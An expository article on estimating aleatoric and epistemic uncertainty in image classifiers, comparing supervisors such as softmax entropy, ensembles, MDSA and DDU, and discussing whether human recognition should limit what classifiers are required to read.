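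Aleatoric uncertainty, often called irreducible, is irreducible only for a fixed kind of input. *JUCAL* notes that measuring something else can reduce it. For example, seeing the rest of a zip code can settle whether a digit is a 4 or a 9.

A common way to estimate both kinds is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points, which gives an ensemble. The entropy of their averaged softmax outputs splits into two parts:

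entropy of the average = average entropy + disagreement

The average entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement, called mutual information, estimates epistemic uncertainty. The table gives an example in bits, using invented outputs from two networks.

| Image | Network A | Network B | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A figure between 3 and 5 | 50% 3, 50% 5 | 50% 3, 50% 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
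| A shoe | 100% 3 | 100% 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Another shoe | 100% 8 | 100% 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The halfway figure and the first shoe have the same total entropy, so they can be distinguished only by how it is split. Neither number can be used to detect the second shoe, because both networks happen to make the same confident mistake.

### Sixteen supervisors on four kinds of input

To compare 16 supervisors, Weiss and colleagues tested how well each one told ordinary images from four kinds of difficult ones:

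- ambiguous images from their own generator, AmbiGuess
- adversarial images, which four attack methods had altered slightly to fool the classifier
- corrupted images from existing collections, with changes such as added noise
- invalid images, for which they gave clothing to a digit classifier and digits to a clothing classifier

They used four network designs and trained each one five times. They measured performance by AUC-ROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of difficult inputs a supervisor flags against the share of ordinary inputs it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen difficult input gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Suppose three ordinary inputs, all digits, get warning scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two difficult inputs, both shoes, get 0.5 and 0.9. The shoe has the higher score in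 five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect supervisor scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the supervisor tends to give difficult inputs lower warning scores than ordinary ones.

The table gives results for six of the supervisors. The ensembles had 20 networks and have no adversarial results because the attacks target a single network.

| Supervisor | MNIST: ambiguous | MNIST: adversarial | MNIST: corrupted | MNIST: invalid | Fashion-MNIST: ambiguous | Fashion-MNIST: invalid |
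|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Ensemble, total entropy | 0.97 | – | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Ensemble, disagreement | 0.84 | – | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| DSA | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| MDSA | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

DSA and MDSA compare the classifier's internal activations for a new image with its activations for the training images. MDSA uses the Mahalanobis distance from the average for the predicted class:

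distance = √((v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ))

Here v is the new image's list of activations, μ is the average list, and Σ describes how much the activations vary and how they vary together. The formula measures each difference relative to the usual variation. If one activation typically varies by 1 and another, unrelated one by 10, a difference of 5 in the first alone gives a distance of 5, while the same difference in the second alone gives 0.5.

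Softmax entropy separates ambiguous digits from ordinary ones almost perfectly on MNIST, but it is much weaker on clothing images. MDSA is excellent on clothing but worse than chance on digits, where its score of 0.31 means that it usually rated ambiguous digits as more typical than ordinary ones. A user who set MDSA to refuse unusual inputs would mostly keep the ambiguous digits.

The autoencoder, which scores an image by its reconstruction error, recognised clothing as invalid perfectly when it was trained on digits. When it was trained on clothing and digits were the invalid inputs, it scored 0.49, no better than chance. An autoencoder trained to rebuild clothing can apparently rebuild a simple digit too, much as the ImageNet autoencoders could rebuild images that showed no object. MDSA dropped only from 0.98 to 0.95 after the same swap, so it seems a safer choice when the ordinary images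 are more complex than the invalid ones.

The ensemble's disagreement should not detect ambiguous digits, but on MNIST it scored 0.84 on them, nearly as high as its 0.88 on clothing. So the clear split in the earlier example doesn't hold for these networks. On Fashion-MNIST, the disagreement mostly didn't detect ambiguous images, scoring 0.57, but it was also mediocre at detecting digits.

### How far these scores apply

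As in their check of the AmbiGuess images, Weiss and colleagues deliberately trained these classifiers partly on ambiguous images, so the ambiguous test images resembled the training data. This partly explains the low scores of DSA and MDSA, which flag images that differ from the training data. Without ambiguous images in training, DSA and MDSA might flag more of the ambiguous test images.

Softmax entropy may also have done better because the classifiers were trained on ambiguous images and learned which figures call for an undecided answer. But this training doesn't seem to explain the whole result, since classifiers with ordinary training still gave ambiguous digits an average entropy of 0.73, compared with 0.10 for ordinary digits. Adding ambiguous images to the training set widened the gap, with averages of 1.22 and 0.15, and lowered accuracy on ordinary digits only from 97.4% to 97.0%.

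The adversarial results depend on how the attacks were made. An attack that stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes leaves the softmax output close to undecided, so its high entropy reveals the attack. If an attacker continued until the wrong digit had a probability of nearly 100%, the entropy would be too low to reveal the attack. The attacks also targeted only the classifier, so the 0.94 for MDSA may overstate how well this supervisor performs against an attacker who knows about it.

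Images of clothing are easy to recognise as invalid inputs to a digit classifier. A supervisor for scanned forms would mostly have to catch scribbles, which have the same kinds of strokes, size and background as real digits. Weiss and colleagues didn't test scribbles. A supervisor with an excellent AUC-ROC can also raise many false alarms when invalid inputs are rare. For example, one with an AUC-ROC of about 0.99 might flag 95% of scribbles and 5% of ordinary digits. If 2,000 of a million boxes contain scribbles, it flags 1,900 scribbles and 49,900 ordinary digits, so more than 96% of its warnings are false.

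### Checking familiarity before ambiguity

No supervisor in the comparison did well on everything, and Weiss and colleagues recommend using several. Mukhoti and colleagues had already described a simple way to combine two measurements in a single network, which they named Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, or DDU. It works in five steps:

1. Train a classifier with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch the differences between inputs.
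2. Run the training images through it and record their features, the values just before the network turns them into class scores.
3. Fit one bell-shaped cloud, a Gaussian, to the features of each class.
4. For a new image, calculate the density of the clouds at its features. If the density is low, the image is unfamiliar, and the system should ignore the softmax output.
5. If the density is high, look at the softmax entropy. Low entropy suggests a clear image, and high entropy an ambiguous one.

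The density at features z is q(z) = Σ q(z|y) q(y), where q(y) is class y's share of the training images and q(z|y) is the density of that class's cloud of features at z. A figure between a 3 and a 5 can have both high density and high entropy. A shoe should have low density, in which case the 97% probability that the classifier gives to 8 can be disregarded.

The order of the last two steps matters because softmax entropy means little for unfamiliar images. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that if two images have the same total entropy under an ensemble, but its networks disagree more about one of them, at least one network must have lower entropy on that image than on the other. A developer who trains a single network can't know in advance whether it will behave this way.

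Step 4 works only if unfamiliar images get unfamiliar features. A classifier learns to keep whatever separates its classes and can throw the rest away, so a handbag with a round handle might end up with the features of a 0. Researchers call this feature collapse. Spectral normalisation, together with connections that carry each layer's input past it, is meant to keep the network close to this condition:

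K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

Here d is a distance, f(x) is the list of features for image x, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower limit stops the network from giving very different images the same features, and the upper limit stops tiny changes to an image from changing its features a lot.

One test used ordinary and ambiguous digits as the familiar images and clothing as the unfamiliar ones. Two older networks without these precautions gave the two groups overlapping densities, while a network with them kept the groups apart. The softmax entropy of the clothing images ranged from low to high.

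DDU also did well on small photographs. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, it separated CIFAR-10 photographs from SVHN's house numbers with an AUC-ROC of 0.979, compared with 0.944 for softmax entropy and 0.977 for an ensemble of five networks. But on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers, DDU reached only 0.59 to 0.63 with the two networks that followed DDU's design. This was better than softmax entropy's 0.50 or 0.51, but much too low to rely on.

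Mukhoti and colleagues also tested whether DDU selects ambiguous images for an expert to label. From a pool of 1,000 ordinary and 60,000 ambiguous digits, a program selected which ones to have labelled for training. When it selected by feature density, the classifier reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled digits. With softmax entropy, accuracy never rose much above 50%, because the program kept selecting digits that had no clearly correct label.

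DDU still can't choose between all three responses in the ultrasound example. The scan with an implant and the picture of a desk lamp both get a low density because their features are unfamiliar, even though an expert can check only the scan for cancer. A digit classifier has the same problem with a clear 5 on grey paper and a picture of a shoe. The simplest solution is to send every unfamiliar input to a person, who can tell the two kinds apart at a glance, but that works only if there aren't too many.

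### Can software separate the two kinds of uncertainty?

Research results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (Kumar, Poggi and colleagues, 2025) reports a nearly complete separation of the two kinds of uncertainty in a program that tracks objects in video. The correlation between the two estimates was only 0.048 across 21,324 detections.

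That number is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kumar and colleagues chose the weights in their epistemic estimate partly to reduce its correlation with the aleatoric one. They also use the Mahalanobis distance from typical features to measure aleatoric uncertainty, reasoning that blurred or half-hidden objects have unusual features. DDU uses nearly the same measurement for epistemic uncertainty. Both choices can work for their own purposes, but a lack of correlation between two estimates doesn't show that either is correctly labelled.

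A better test is to compare the estimates with something outside the model. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) does this and reports a real separation between its two estimates. The epistemic estimate helped find wrong predictions, while the aleatoric estimate was almost the same for right and wrong ones. The aleatoric estimate followed disagreement between people, but only on datasets that recorded such disagreement. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that a network's uncertainty on their generated digits matched people's disagreement well only after the network was trained on people's answers.

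Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the values to predict from known random processes, which let them calculate the true uncertainty. They then ranked the inputs by true uncertainty and compared this ranking with those from 17 methods. The rank correlations were between 0.42 and 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and between 0.16 and 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty, so even the best methods recover epistemic uncertainty only moderately well. The methods predicted numbers from tabular data, and image classifiers may behave differently.

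Spectral normalisation, which DDU depends on, improved the epistemic estimates of the four methods that derive them from a single network's features, but made no difference for ensembles. This is some support for DDU's design from outside its original tests, although DDU wasn't among the 17 methods.

A correlation between the two estimates isn't necessarily a failure, because the true values can also be correlated. Wizgall and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between the true aleatoric uncertainty and one standard form of the true epistemic uncertainty. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger correlation, 0.87, on CIFAR-10 test photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. They treated the share of people who chose each label as its true probability. The correlation is presumably this high because classifiers make most of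 their avoidable mistakes on images that people also find ambiguous.

Paplhám and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty by regret, a classifier's expected cost minus that of the best possible classifier. If 60% of people call a figure a 3 and 40% call it a 5, the best answer is wrong 40% of the time. A classifier that answers 5 is wrong 60% of the time, so its regret is 0.2. Chow's rule looks at the whole 0.6. Paplhám and colleagues prove that if a system has to limit both its total errors and its regret, it should accept an input when

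(1 − λ)A + λE ≤ τ

Here A is the unavoidable part of the error, E is the regret, and τ is a threshold. With λ = ½, this is Chow's rule, and with λ = 1, only the regret counts.

A system could therefore benefit from estimating A and E separately, but current methods gain little by doing so. On most of the datasets, the total error and the regret ranked the images so similarly that one score was nearly as good as two. On two datasets where the rankings clearly differed, using both of a method's estimates instead of only the better one brought it just 4% and 9% closer to the best possible result.

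Paplhám and colleagues also compared 14 methods, including DDU, on different tasks. On the CIFAR-10 images, how the methods ranked at identifying regret was almost unrelated to how they ranked at spotting unfamiliar images, with rank correlations of 0.18 and 0.04 for two groups of unfamiliar images. A supervisor that is excellent at rejecting unfamiliar images, such as shoes shown to a digit classifier, may therefore be poor at identifying which digits the classifier could have read correctly.

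### Why more training data doesn't solve the problem

Li and colleagues argue that most methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs measure the wrong thing, because doubt about which class an image belongs to differs from doubt about whether it belongs to any. When they compared ImageNet photographs that fit several labels with photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes, methods based on class scores separated the two groups with an AUC-ROC of only about 0.6.

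Distance from the training features can also fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. In one experiment, a network was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then given dogs. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.537, barely better than chance, because the network had never needed any feature that separates dogs from cats. Methods that combined class scores with distances did better on some datasets but not consistently.

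More training data can make disagreement less useful for recognising invalid inputs. Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to shrink as a classifier learns more about its own classes, but a shoe is still an invalid input for a digit classifier, however much the classifier learns about digits. In an experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, Li and colleagues found that an estimate based on epistemic uncertainty became worse at spotting unfamiliar images as the training set grew. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes a similar effect of network size, in which the epistemic estimate can vanish in large models.

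Larger models learn more varied features, which helps distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. But even with the largest model Li and colleagues tested, a program given examples of both ImageNet photographs and the most similar unfamiliar ones couldn't separate them perfectly. A supervisor in use has a harder task because the inputs it will receive aren't known in advance.

A test with wine suggests that inputs close to the training data need a different kind of supervisor from distant ones. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on chemical measurements of white wine and tested whether the models' estimates of epistemic uncertainty could detect red wine. The best methods scored 0.98. When the researchers kept only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, those methods scored between 0.49 and 0.57, and an ensemble did best with 0.67. For a digit classifier,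 shoes are like the distant red wines, and scribbles are probably more like the close ones.

### Eye photographs that a system refused

Refusals have consequences outside the software. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from 11 clinics in Thailand that used a Google system to detect diabetic eye disease. Nurses photographed each patient's retina, and the system either graded the photograph or refused it as too poor to grade. In the first six months it refused 393 of 1,838 photographs (21%).

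Many of the clinics couldn't darken the room properly, which made it hard to take good photographs. Under the study's rules, patients whose photographs were refused had to see an eye specialist, who might be far away, so a refusal could mean a long journey and a missed day of work. Nurses found this frustrating, especially when they thought they could read the photograph themselves, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

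Refusals placed a heavy burden on these patients, which corresponds to a high d in Chow's rule. Refusing some photographs may still have been right, because missing the disease can leave someone blind. But developers who ignore the burden of refusals will set the threshold too strictly. They can also reduce that burden, as the researchers later did by having specialists review a refused photograph together with the patient's records before anybody had to travel.

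An eye has a correct grade even when the photograph is too poor to show it, whereas a shoe given to a digit classifier has no correct digit. A better photograph may therefore reveal the grade, so a system that explains what is wrong with the photograph while the patient is still in the chair could avoid some referrals.

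## Is human recognition the right limit for a classifier?

For handwritten digits, human recognition is a natural limit. People invented the ten classes, and no instrument can measure whether a shape is a 5. The labels also come from people, so a digit classifier's test accuracy already measures agreement with human judgment. If a program replaces a clerk, it's reasonable to expect it to read whatever the clerk could.

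The case for using human recognition as the limit is weaker when the right answer doesn't depend on how people read the image. Even for digits, someone has to decide which people to ask and how to ask them.

### Turning human tolerance into a requirement

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) turns the human standard into a test that a program can run. The rule is that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect the classifier's either. To apply it, the researchers needed to know how much change people tolerate.

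Settings such as "brightness +30%" don't measure this well, because brightening a dark photograph can help the viewer while brightening a pale one hides the object. Hu and colleagues therefore used a measure of visual change:

Δv = 1 − VIF(x, x′)

Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how well the altered image x′ preserves the visible information in the original x. It equals 1 if nothing is lost. Δv is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image.

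About 2,000 people then looked at photographs for 200 milliseconds each and said whether each one showed a car. Hu and colleagues tested eight kinds of change, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs for each, and five people judged every image. The researchers sorted the pairs by Δv and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. This gave two limits for each kind of change, one for how often people were right and one for how often they gave the same answer as for the original.

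| Change | Limit for accuracy | Limit for keeping the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shifted colour channels | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

People can evidently still spot a car in a badly blurred photograph. But these limits depend on the experiment. People might tolerate more distortion if they had more than 200 milliseconds to look. A smaller experiment would also tend to produce higher limits, because a drop in accuracy is harder to detect with fewer answers. The classifier would then face a stricter requirement for no good reason.

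Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. That result is less bad than it sounds, because at least one of them could not have passed given the uncertainty in the measurements. The network ResNet50 lost an estimated 0.45 percentage points of accuracy under Gaussian noise, with a standard error of 0.61 points. With that standard error, it needed to score a full point higher on the noisy images than on the originals to pass. It was already right on 99.5% of the originals, so even a perfect score on the noisy images would not have been enough.

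The sizes of the losses, which are more informative, were between 0.1 and 0.5 points for the networks trained on ImageNet and between 0.8 and 8 points for those trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The requirement also compares a classifier's accuracy on altered images only with its own accuracy on the originals. A classifier that recognises a third of the original cars and a third of the altered ones passes, so a tester needs a separate requirement for accuracy on ordinary images.

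### Classifiers that succeed where people can't

One objection to the human limit is that some classifiers correctly classify images that mean nothing to people. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, started with CIFAR-10 photographs and repeatedly hid the pixel whose loss least reduced a network's confidence, until only 5% of the pixels (about 51 of 1,024) were left. One network correctly classified 95.2% of the full photographs and 94.8% of the remnants. Four people classifying 100 of the remnants averaged 19.2% accuracy, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

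Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on such remnants alone, and these networks reached 92% to 95% accuracy on the remnants of the test images. The researchers conclude that the pixels contain real statistical patterns of the dataset. However, the selection of pixels may itself give the new networks some information about the original network's prediction, because the program kept the pixels that made the original network most confident of that prediction.

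A random choice of pixels avoids this problem. Networks trained and tested on a random 5% of each photograph still got 50% to 54% right, so 51 scattered pixels do contain some information. But when other networks trained on full photographs were given only the chosen pixels, they got just 26% to 29% right. Much of the 95% accuracy therefore seems to be specific to one network.

A pattern can predict the label in a dataset and still be a flaw. Carter and colleagues found a network that recognised pizza in ImageNet images largely from the plate and the table, and traffic lights from pixels of sky. They also mention a cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which dermatologists had placed in the photographs because they already suspected cancer. The ruler predicts cancer in those photographs, but it would be useless in a clinic where dermatologists never used one or always did.

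Testing on data from elsewhere can expose some of these shortcuts. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists can't do. (The journal version is Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*.) For Black patients, the AUC-ROC was 0.97 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. It was still 0.96 to 0.98 when the researchers tested each network on X-rays from the two collections it wasn't trained on, so the networks weren't just relying on quirks of one hospital's X-rays.

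Banerjee and colleagues also looked for simpler explanations. Body mass index alone gave at most 0.55, and disease labels at most 0.61. Reducing the brightness of the bones left the result at 0.94 or higher. They then filtered out the large-scale structure of the X-rays, keeping only fine texture. Networks trained on the filtered images still did well when the filtering was strong enough that the radiologists couldn't tell the images were X-rays.

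Some evidence counts against a general ability of this kind. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports on networks trained with ultrasound videos of the heart. Their predictions of age and sex remained accurate at other institutions, but their predictions of race did not, and seemed to come from characteristics that happened to differ between the groups. This doesn't refute the X-ray result, which concerns a different kind of image. But nobody has identified the feature that the X-ray networks use, and Banerjee and colleagues allow that a combination of known differences might explain the result. Such a combination could exist at all three hospitals.

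These results show that a classifier can correctly classify some inputs that people can't recognize. They are weaker evidence against using human recognition to limit what people can require of a classifier. A tester who excludes the 51-pixel remnants from the validity domain only agrees not to count the classifier's mistakes on them, and the classifier may still get them right.

Whether people can read the image also matters for safety. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to find disease, froze it, and trained only a new last layer to predict race. The result for Black patients was 0.86, so the network had picked up information about race even though it was trained only to find disease. If such a network misdiagnosed Black patients because of this information, a radiologist looking at the same X-rays couldn't tell.

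### Do people see more than they report?

A second objection is that images may be called "unrecognisable to people" too soon. The images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved in 2014 look like patterns or static, yet networks confidently label them as bagels or robins. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had named such images and asked them to guess its answers. Given two labels, participants picked the machine's label 74% of the time.

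People also did better than chance with other images and more labels. Zhou and Firestone report an experiment in which participants saw MNIST digits that had been altered until a network misread them, and tried to guess the network's wrong answer. 89% of participants did better than chance. In another experiment, participants were asked "What is this?" and given 48 labels to choose from, and 90% of them agreed with the machine more often than chance.

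Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that these percentages count people who agreed with the machine more often than chance, however small the margin. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone who matched the machine twice counted as agreeing with it, and so did half of those who matched it once. By that method, 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing with the machine. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated how often people's answers matched the machine's.

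| Images | Labels or images to choose from | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense patterns | 2 | 74% | 50% |
| Nonsense patterns | 48 | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static | 8 | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 16% | 11% |

The first two rows use the same 48 images. If people either knew the machine's label or guessed blindly, choosing it 74% of the time from two labels would mean that they knew it for 48% of the images, while choosing it 10% of the time from 48 labels would mean that they knew it for only 8%. People can probably often rule out a bad label without recognising anything. For example, a round golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel, but it could also be many other golden things.

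Dujmović and colleagues tested this by choosing alternative labels that would compete with the network's. For an image of a bright orange curve that the network called a volcano, they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Over ten such images, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 49.8% when the alternatives were random. A low score was to be expected with competing labels, but the network had chosen "volcano" with more than 99% confidence from 1,000 labels that included all three alternatives.

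The most relevant result for digit classifiers comes from nonsense images that a network confidently classified as digits. When people chose among the ten digits, their answers for the static-like images matched the network's no more often than chance. Their answers for the images with regular patterns matched only slightly more often. So there is little evidence that people see a 3 in such an image when the network classifies it as a 3.

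Smaller effects on people do exist. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that faint changes designed to mislead networks also influence people. Dujmović and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people saw altered photographs for around 70 milliseconds and their accuracy fell by less than 10%. That effect is much smaller than confidently calling an elephant a clock. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) argues that there are no known adversarial examples for people in the proper sense, and that hard images, ambiguous images and visual illusions are different things.

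Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as though it is a dog. The output of a classifier with a fixed list of classes can't show this difference, and neither could the answers of their participants, who had to pick a label. Someone who says that a scribble looks more like a 7 than a 4 is only comparing the two, and the strict definition of validity requires a confident reading.

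### Which people, and how many must agree?

The human standard also assumes that people give the same answer. *Humanity's First Exam* tested 315 candidate questions, all meant to be easy for people, on four people each. Only 80.3% of the 1,260 answers were right. All four people were right on 50.5% of the questions, and at least three were right on 79.7%. If these questions were images, the validity domain would include about half of them if all four people had to be right, and about four-fifths if one could be wrong.

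A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers to the person's own mistake, not to ambiguity in the question. For example, three of four people omitted or added a letter when they listed the capital letters in a sentence. So a question can have a clear answer even if most people get it wrong. The same may be true of some images, in which case a tester who excludes every image that somebody misreads may throw out fair tests along with ambiguous ones.

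Suppose five judges each read a certain kind of digit correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If all five must be right, only 59% of those digits pass, while a simple majority passes 99%. A majority vote works well against careless mistakes, but less well when people consistently read a digit differently, as some of the variMNIST participants did.

The right judges also depend on the task. Crowdworkers are a sensible choice for digits on modern forms, but not for old handwriting or chest X-rays. How long the judges should look depends on the task too. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, participants had a fifth of a second, while the people who supplied the original labels could look for as long as they liked. A standard based on a quick glance may suit a car that has to react immediately, but it makes little sense for a scan that a specialist would study for several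 minutes.

### Classes with no sharp edge

Better judges can't remove every difficulty, because some classes shade into each other. *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (Kamberov, 2025) studies pairs of inputs that people can't tell apart but a classifier labels differently. Such pairs arise because many invisible changes can add up to a visible one. If people notice only differences in brightness of at least 2%, then 117 steps, each too small to notice, lead from a brightness of 1 to a brightness of 10. A program that labels the first light "dim" and the last "bright" has to change its answer at one of those steps, so it gives different labels to two lights that look identical.

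The same argument applies to digits. We can turn a clear 3 in the MNIST format into a clear 5 by changing one pixel by one grey level at a time. This takes at most 784 × 255 = 199,920 steps, each too small to see. A classifier that labels both the 3 and the 5 correctly must change its answer at some step. Adding a "not a digit" answer doesn't avoid this, because the classifier then has to switch from 3 to "not a digit" at some step.

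Kamberov calls a problem with m classes well defined if some classifier can use all m labels and still give the same label to any two inputs that people can't tell apart. Two inputs belong to the same group if a chain of inputs connects them and people can't tell each input in the chain from the next. With two or more classes, the problem is well defined exactly when there are at least m groups. All possible MNIST-sized images form a single group, so labelling every one of them with ten digits is not a well-defined problem, and no amount of training can make a classifier fully robust on it.

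Under the strict definition, the validity domain contains clear 3s and clear 5s but leaves out the figures between them, which may break every chain of small changes from a 3 to a 5. If it does, a fully robust classifier is possible inside the domain, but the problem recurs at the edge, where some valid images look the same as invalid ones. Under the broad definition, the figures in between are valid and the chain remains, but the classifier can switch from 3 to 5 without harm where both answers are acceptable.

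This proof shows that such pairs exist, but not how often a user would meet one. A person who labelled the 199,921 images one by one would also have to switch labels somewhere. Testers should therefore leave a margin between their test inputs and the limit of human recognition. A mistake on a digit that nearly everyone reads the same way is good evidence of a fault, but a mistake on a digit right at the limit is very little evidence of one.

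### Current models on images that are easy for people

The human standard is still useful because current models sometimes fail it. The final version of *Humanity's First Exam* has 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter measure requires a model to answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. On average, the same five models met it for 85.8% of the groups.

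The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the stricter measure. If its mistakes were independent, it would have completed only about 70% of the groups (0.978^16). So its mistakes mostly occur on the same few questions, and asking again rarely helps.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). An AI model assigned these causes, and a second model agreed in 84% of cases. More reasoning barely helped with visual questions. When the researchers cut the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score on the stricter measure fell from 97.5% to 55.1% for mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% for visual ones.

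Two other recent tests support the same conclusion. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent model weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified the causes of 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual tasks. Errors in perception caused 53% of the failures, and errors in abstract reasoning caused only 5%. Most of the rest involved things the picture didn't directly show, such as objects behind an obstacle. When at least five models failed on a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason.

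These rates don't apply to ordinary photographs, because *Humanity's First Exam* uses questions that earlier models had got wrong. They do show that whether a model passes depends on how the human standard is defined. Individual people averaged 90.8% on the original questions in the final set, and 12 of the 18 models scored higher than that on the full set. Most of these models therefore meet the standard of one person's average accuracy, but all of them fail if they must be right wherever people agree. On average, the models did slightly worse on the questions that all four people had solved (89%) than on those that one person had missed (93%).

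### When the right answer doesn't depend on the image's readers

Whether human recognition is the right limit depends mainly on where the right answer comes from. If the question is whether a drawing looks like a cat, the answer is whatever competent people say, and an image that they can't classify has no right answer to miss. If the question is whether a mole is cancerous, a biopsy can answer it even when every dermatologist looking at the photograph is unsure or wrong. (A pathologist has to read the biopsy, so people are still involved, but the result doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the photograph.)

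Many medical tasks are of the second kind. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes networks that predict blood pressure and smoking from photographs of the retina, and patients' reported pain from X-rays of the knee. The right answers come from a blood-pressure cuff or from the patient. Self-reported race also comes from the patient, so the researchers could check the networks' predictions of race even on X-rays that radiologists could not interpret.

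For such tasks, disagreement or doubt among experts doesn't prove that an image is ambiguous. Suppose 1,000 moles look equally suspicious to dermatologists, and biopsies find cancer in 300. A dermatologist can only give each mole a 30% chance of being cancerous. If a classifier can sort the moles into one group of 500 with 250 cancers and another of 500 with 50, it uses information that the experts missed, and the probabilities become 50% and 10%. Limiting the validity domain to moles that experts can confidently classify would exclude the cases in which the classifier is most useful.

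Requiring a right answer for every biopsied mole would also be a mistake, because the photograph may not contain the answer. A fairer requirement is that the classifier's probabilities match the biopsy results on photographs taken under stated conditions at hospitals that didn't supply the training data. Testing at other hospitals matters because a network that relies on rulers in the photographs would also appear to find information that experts had missed.

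Handwriting is somewhere between the two kinds of task. A bank wants to know which digit the customer meant, and it can sometimes check this against the amount written in words. The right reading of an open-topped 9 is then 9, even if most people read it as a 4. But the bank can't reasonably expect a program given only that digit to read it differently from most people, so human recognition is still a good limit for the program.

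Even when a biopsy determines the correct label, people have to decide which photographs belong to the task. A dermatologist can see at a glance that a picture shows a shoe, or that a mole is out of focus, without knowing whether the mole is cancerous.
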